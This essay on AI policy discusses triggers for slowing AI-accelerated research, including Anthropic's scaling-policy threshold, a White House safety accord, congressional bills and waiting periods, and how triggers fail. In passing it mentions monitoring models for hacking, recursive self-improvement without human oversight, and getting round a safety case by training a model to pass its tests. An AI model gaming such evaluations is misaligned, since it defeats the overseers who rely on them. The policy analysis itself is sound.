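Most of the rough estimates of this gain given earlier were well above 0.06, so a government that needed four years would already be late. The four years come from a reader who estimated, in a comment on an AI Futures Project post, that an enforceable rule would take four to six years, including one to two for an agency to draft it, consult the public and publish the final version. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. Neither comment is strong evidence, but both readers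 could be right, since a short emergency law is much quicker to write and pass than a detailed set of rules. A third reader suggested drafting the bill now, so that it is ready when an incident creates the political will to pass it.

Preparation also eases Collingridge's dilemma. An agency that can respond in three months can wait until the reading reaches 0.84, when the evidence will be much better than at 0.06.

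### When to act on a doubtful alarm

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for acting on uncertain warnings. If protecting a crop from frost costs C, and frost would otherwise destroy a crop worth L, the farmer should protect it whenever the chance of frost is above C ÷ L. If protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, the farmer should protect the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 5%.

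Suppose the farmer gets 100 warnings, each with a 10% chance of being right. Acting on all of them costs 100, and ignoring them all costs 200, because ten frosts each destroy crops worth 20. The farmer should therefore act every time, even though 90 of the warnings are false. By the same rule, a government facing these costs should act on the alarm in the earlier example, which is right only 30% of the time.

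The rule assumes that the action works and that a false alarm costs nothing more than the action itself. If the action would avert only half of the loss, the limit doubles to 10%. A false alarm about AI could also do harm of its own, for example by delaying medical treatments, handing the lead to a less careful rival or teaching officials to ignore the next alarm. If that harm is H, the limit becomes

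(C + H) ÷ (L + H)

With H at 4, a government should act only if the probability is above 21%.

Sometimes it is better to wait for more evidence. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and three more months would settle whether it is. With H at 4, acting now has an expected loss of 3.8. Waiting is better unless a real danger has more than about a 61% chance of becoming unstoppable in those three months. If false alarms did no extra harm, the expected loss from acting now would be only 1, and the 61% figure would fall to about 12%.

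People who think AI could kill everyone may put L so high that almost any probability justifies acting. The formula doesn't establish whether they are right, but it shows that they need to estimate the harm of acting too early as carefully as the loss. A plan can also have several triggers, with minor steps such as extra reporting at low probabilities and more disruptive steps such as a pause at higher probabilities.

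### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a trigger for AI-accelerated research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers it met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
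- The rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective, a year at double the rate makes it 81 times more effective.

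The word "expect" lets the company respond before it reaches the threshold. This matters because, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished.

Zinner traces how Anthropic's filings for investors changed within about two weeks as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it stated that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall pace and what it expected of future models, not by what current models had shown. The two statements are compatible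 because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

Outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic didn't disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had removed its forecasts from METR's published assessment.

Anthropic's planned responses for this moment include ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats, and more thorough tests of its models' behaviour. It also planned to publish its findings and have at least one outside expert review them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment at this threshold as pursuing the goals in the company's safety roadmap, which Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. None of these measures limits how fast the company develops AI.

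Anthropic makes one conditional promise to delay development. If it has a model past the threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so this condition may never be met.

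On 30 November, Amodei announced stronger measures: the training delay, the pause in general releases and the 14-day waiting period. He presented them as a start on following the law he wants Congress to pass. They went beyond the responses planned in the policy, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December. The trigger had alerted the company, but the company had to decide separately how to slow down.

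### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The company signatories, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, were the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

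1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, and Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

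The voluntary White House AI safety accord does not limit the speed of AI development. It also sets no trigger, meaning a level of capability or rate of progress at which a company must do something different. Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of its practices.

The agreement's most useful part is probably the outside auditor, if the auditor is free to report bad news. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes wording under which each company will "partner with" an auditor, which seems to let each company choose its own. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors, which is a good question even though Desai runs a firm that sells such audits.

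### Bills and a proposed compact

Some proposed laws go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals by members of Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright, as Reason described in November. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed an international "Manchester Compact", according to a November statement from the Prime Minister's Office.

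| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Let the government block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before the release of an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | Introduced in September, not law |
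| Manchester Compact | Commit countries to human control of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks | Proposal that Britain will pursue as chair of the G20 in 2027 |

Requiring approval before release would do little about AI that speeds up AI research, because companies can use a model in their own research without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a speed limit, but most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If the gain of the research loop doubles every year, the act would have to pass before the gain exceeds about 0.35 for those measures to start before the gain reaches the threshold of 1.

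### Three kinds of brake

Amodei opposes stopping AI development, which he thinks would be neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that companies can build it safely. But he wants a law to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, where a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. Companies have used AI for small parts of this work for years, so the law needs a line somewhere between that use and full recursive self-improvement. Amodei proposes the waiting period as that line. He also wants the government to be able to block the training or use of models that present an unacceptable risk.

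Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project support a waiting period but want it to be longer. Among other ways to slow AI development, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. A developer would then need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to train or use. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

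| Brake | What an inspector has to find out | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | When training ended, and who has used the model since | Define the end of training early, or make many small improvements |
| Cap on research computing | How much computing goes to research | Label research as customer service |
| Safety case | Whether the argument for safety is convincing | Find a sympathetic reviewer, or train the model to do well on the tests |

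Of the three, only a safety case directly addresses whether a model is dangerous. It could let a safe model through quickly and hold a dangerous one for years. But Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to judge their own risks. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse this kind of power, for example by slowing research everywhere except at a favoured company.

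Caps and waiting periods are easier to check, but they treat safe and dangerous models alike. They can also have side effects. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post worried that a long wait would let capabilities build up without anyone gaining practical experience of how the new models behave.

When people have to act on a trigger quickly, ease of checking probably matters most. A cap or a wait could start automatically when an indicator reaches its limit, and a good safety case could end it. This would postpone the hardest judgement until there is time to make it, and disagreement about the evidence would prolong the slowdown instead of preventing it.

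### Whether China would pause

US officials give a different reason for not slowing down. In September, according to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

This is a serious argument against a long pause by America alone. It is weaker against a slowdown shorter than the American lead, and it doesn't apply to a trigger that takes effect only if China accepts the same limit. Bessent is also predicting how China would respond to an offer that America hasn't made.

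Lifland's group wants to make that offer. They want America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing anyway, America would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This plan gives up some of the lead to find out whether Bessent is right. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but he would keep the export controls on chips and doesn't want a pause.

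Both governments could prepare for a deal before deciding whether they want one. In September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Inspections take longer to arrange. After America and the Soviet Union agreed in December 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, America had to create a new inspection agency, and inspections began about seven months after the agreement. The inspectors were checking for missiles, which are much easier to recognise than a forbidden use of a data centre.

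### How triggers fail

Vague wording is the simplest way for a trigger to fail. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers found that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, according to Anthropic's policy page (Anthropic, 2026). Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress takes roughly a tenfold speed-up of researchers, about five times the speed-up required by the second reading. In April, the company clarified that it meant the rate of progress. The current version still depends on what is "plausible" and what "seems likely", so two honest people could apply it to the same data and disagree.

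Companies can also revise a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic once finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. It explained that rushing makes the tests worse, which is reasonable, but the change also made the deadline easier to meet.

The rewrite in February mattered much more. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had promised to reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The race models support that argument, but Anthropic still gave up the promise as the danger it was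 meant for came closer.

A notice period would make such revisions harder. Anthropic has to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. If any change that weakened a trigger took six months to take effect, a company couldn't rewrite its policy just before reaching the threshold.

The third weakness is that the company bound by the trigger also takes the measurement. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too. To its credit, Anthropic declared its threshold met when it could have waited for more data. But the declaration required little sacrifice, because the planned response did not include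 slowing down. A company would be under much more pressure to conclude that it was just short of a threshold if crossing it meant stopping a training run.

Outside evaluators help only if the company can't revoke their access. METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and one of the AI Futures Project's readers pointed out that a company can allow such access while the findings are harmless and withdraw it when the findings would restrict training. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, and AI evaluators would need the same right.

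A trigger that avoids these faults could be a finding, by an evaluator with a legal right of access, that a developer's models have improved at 1.5 times the normal rate for two quarters in a row. Within 30 days of that finding, every developer would have to start waiting 60 days before using a new model for research. This rule would end when the rate had stayed below 1.5 times normal for a year, or when the regulator accepted a safety case. The 1.5 threshold is a guess, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already above it.
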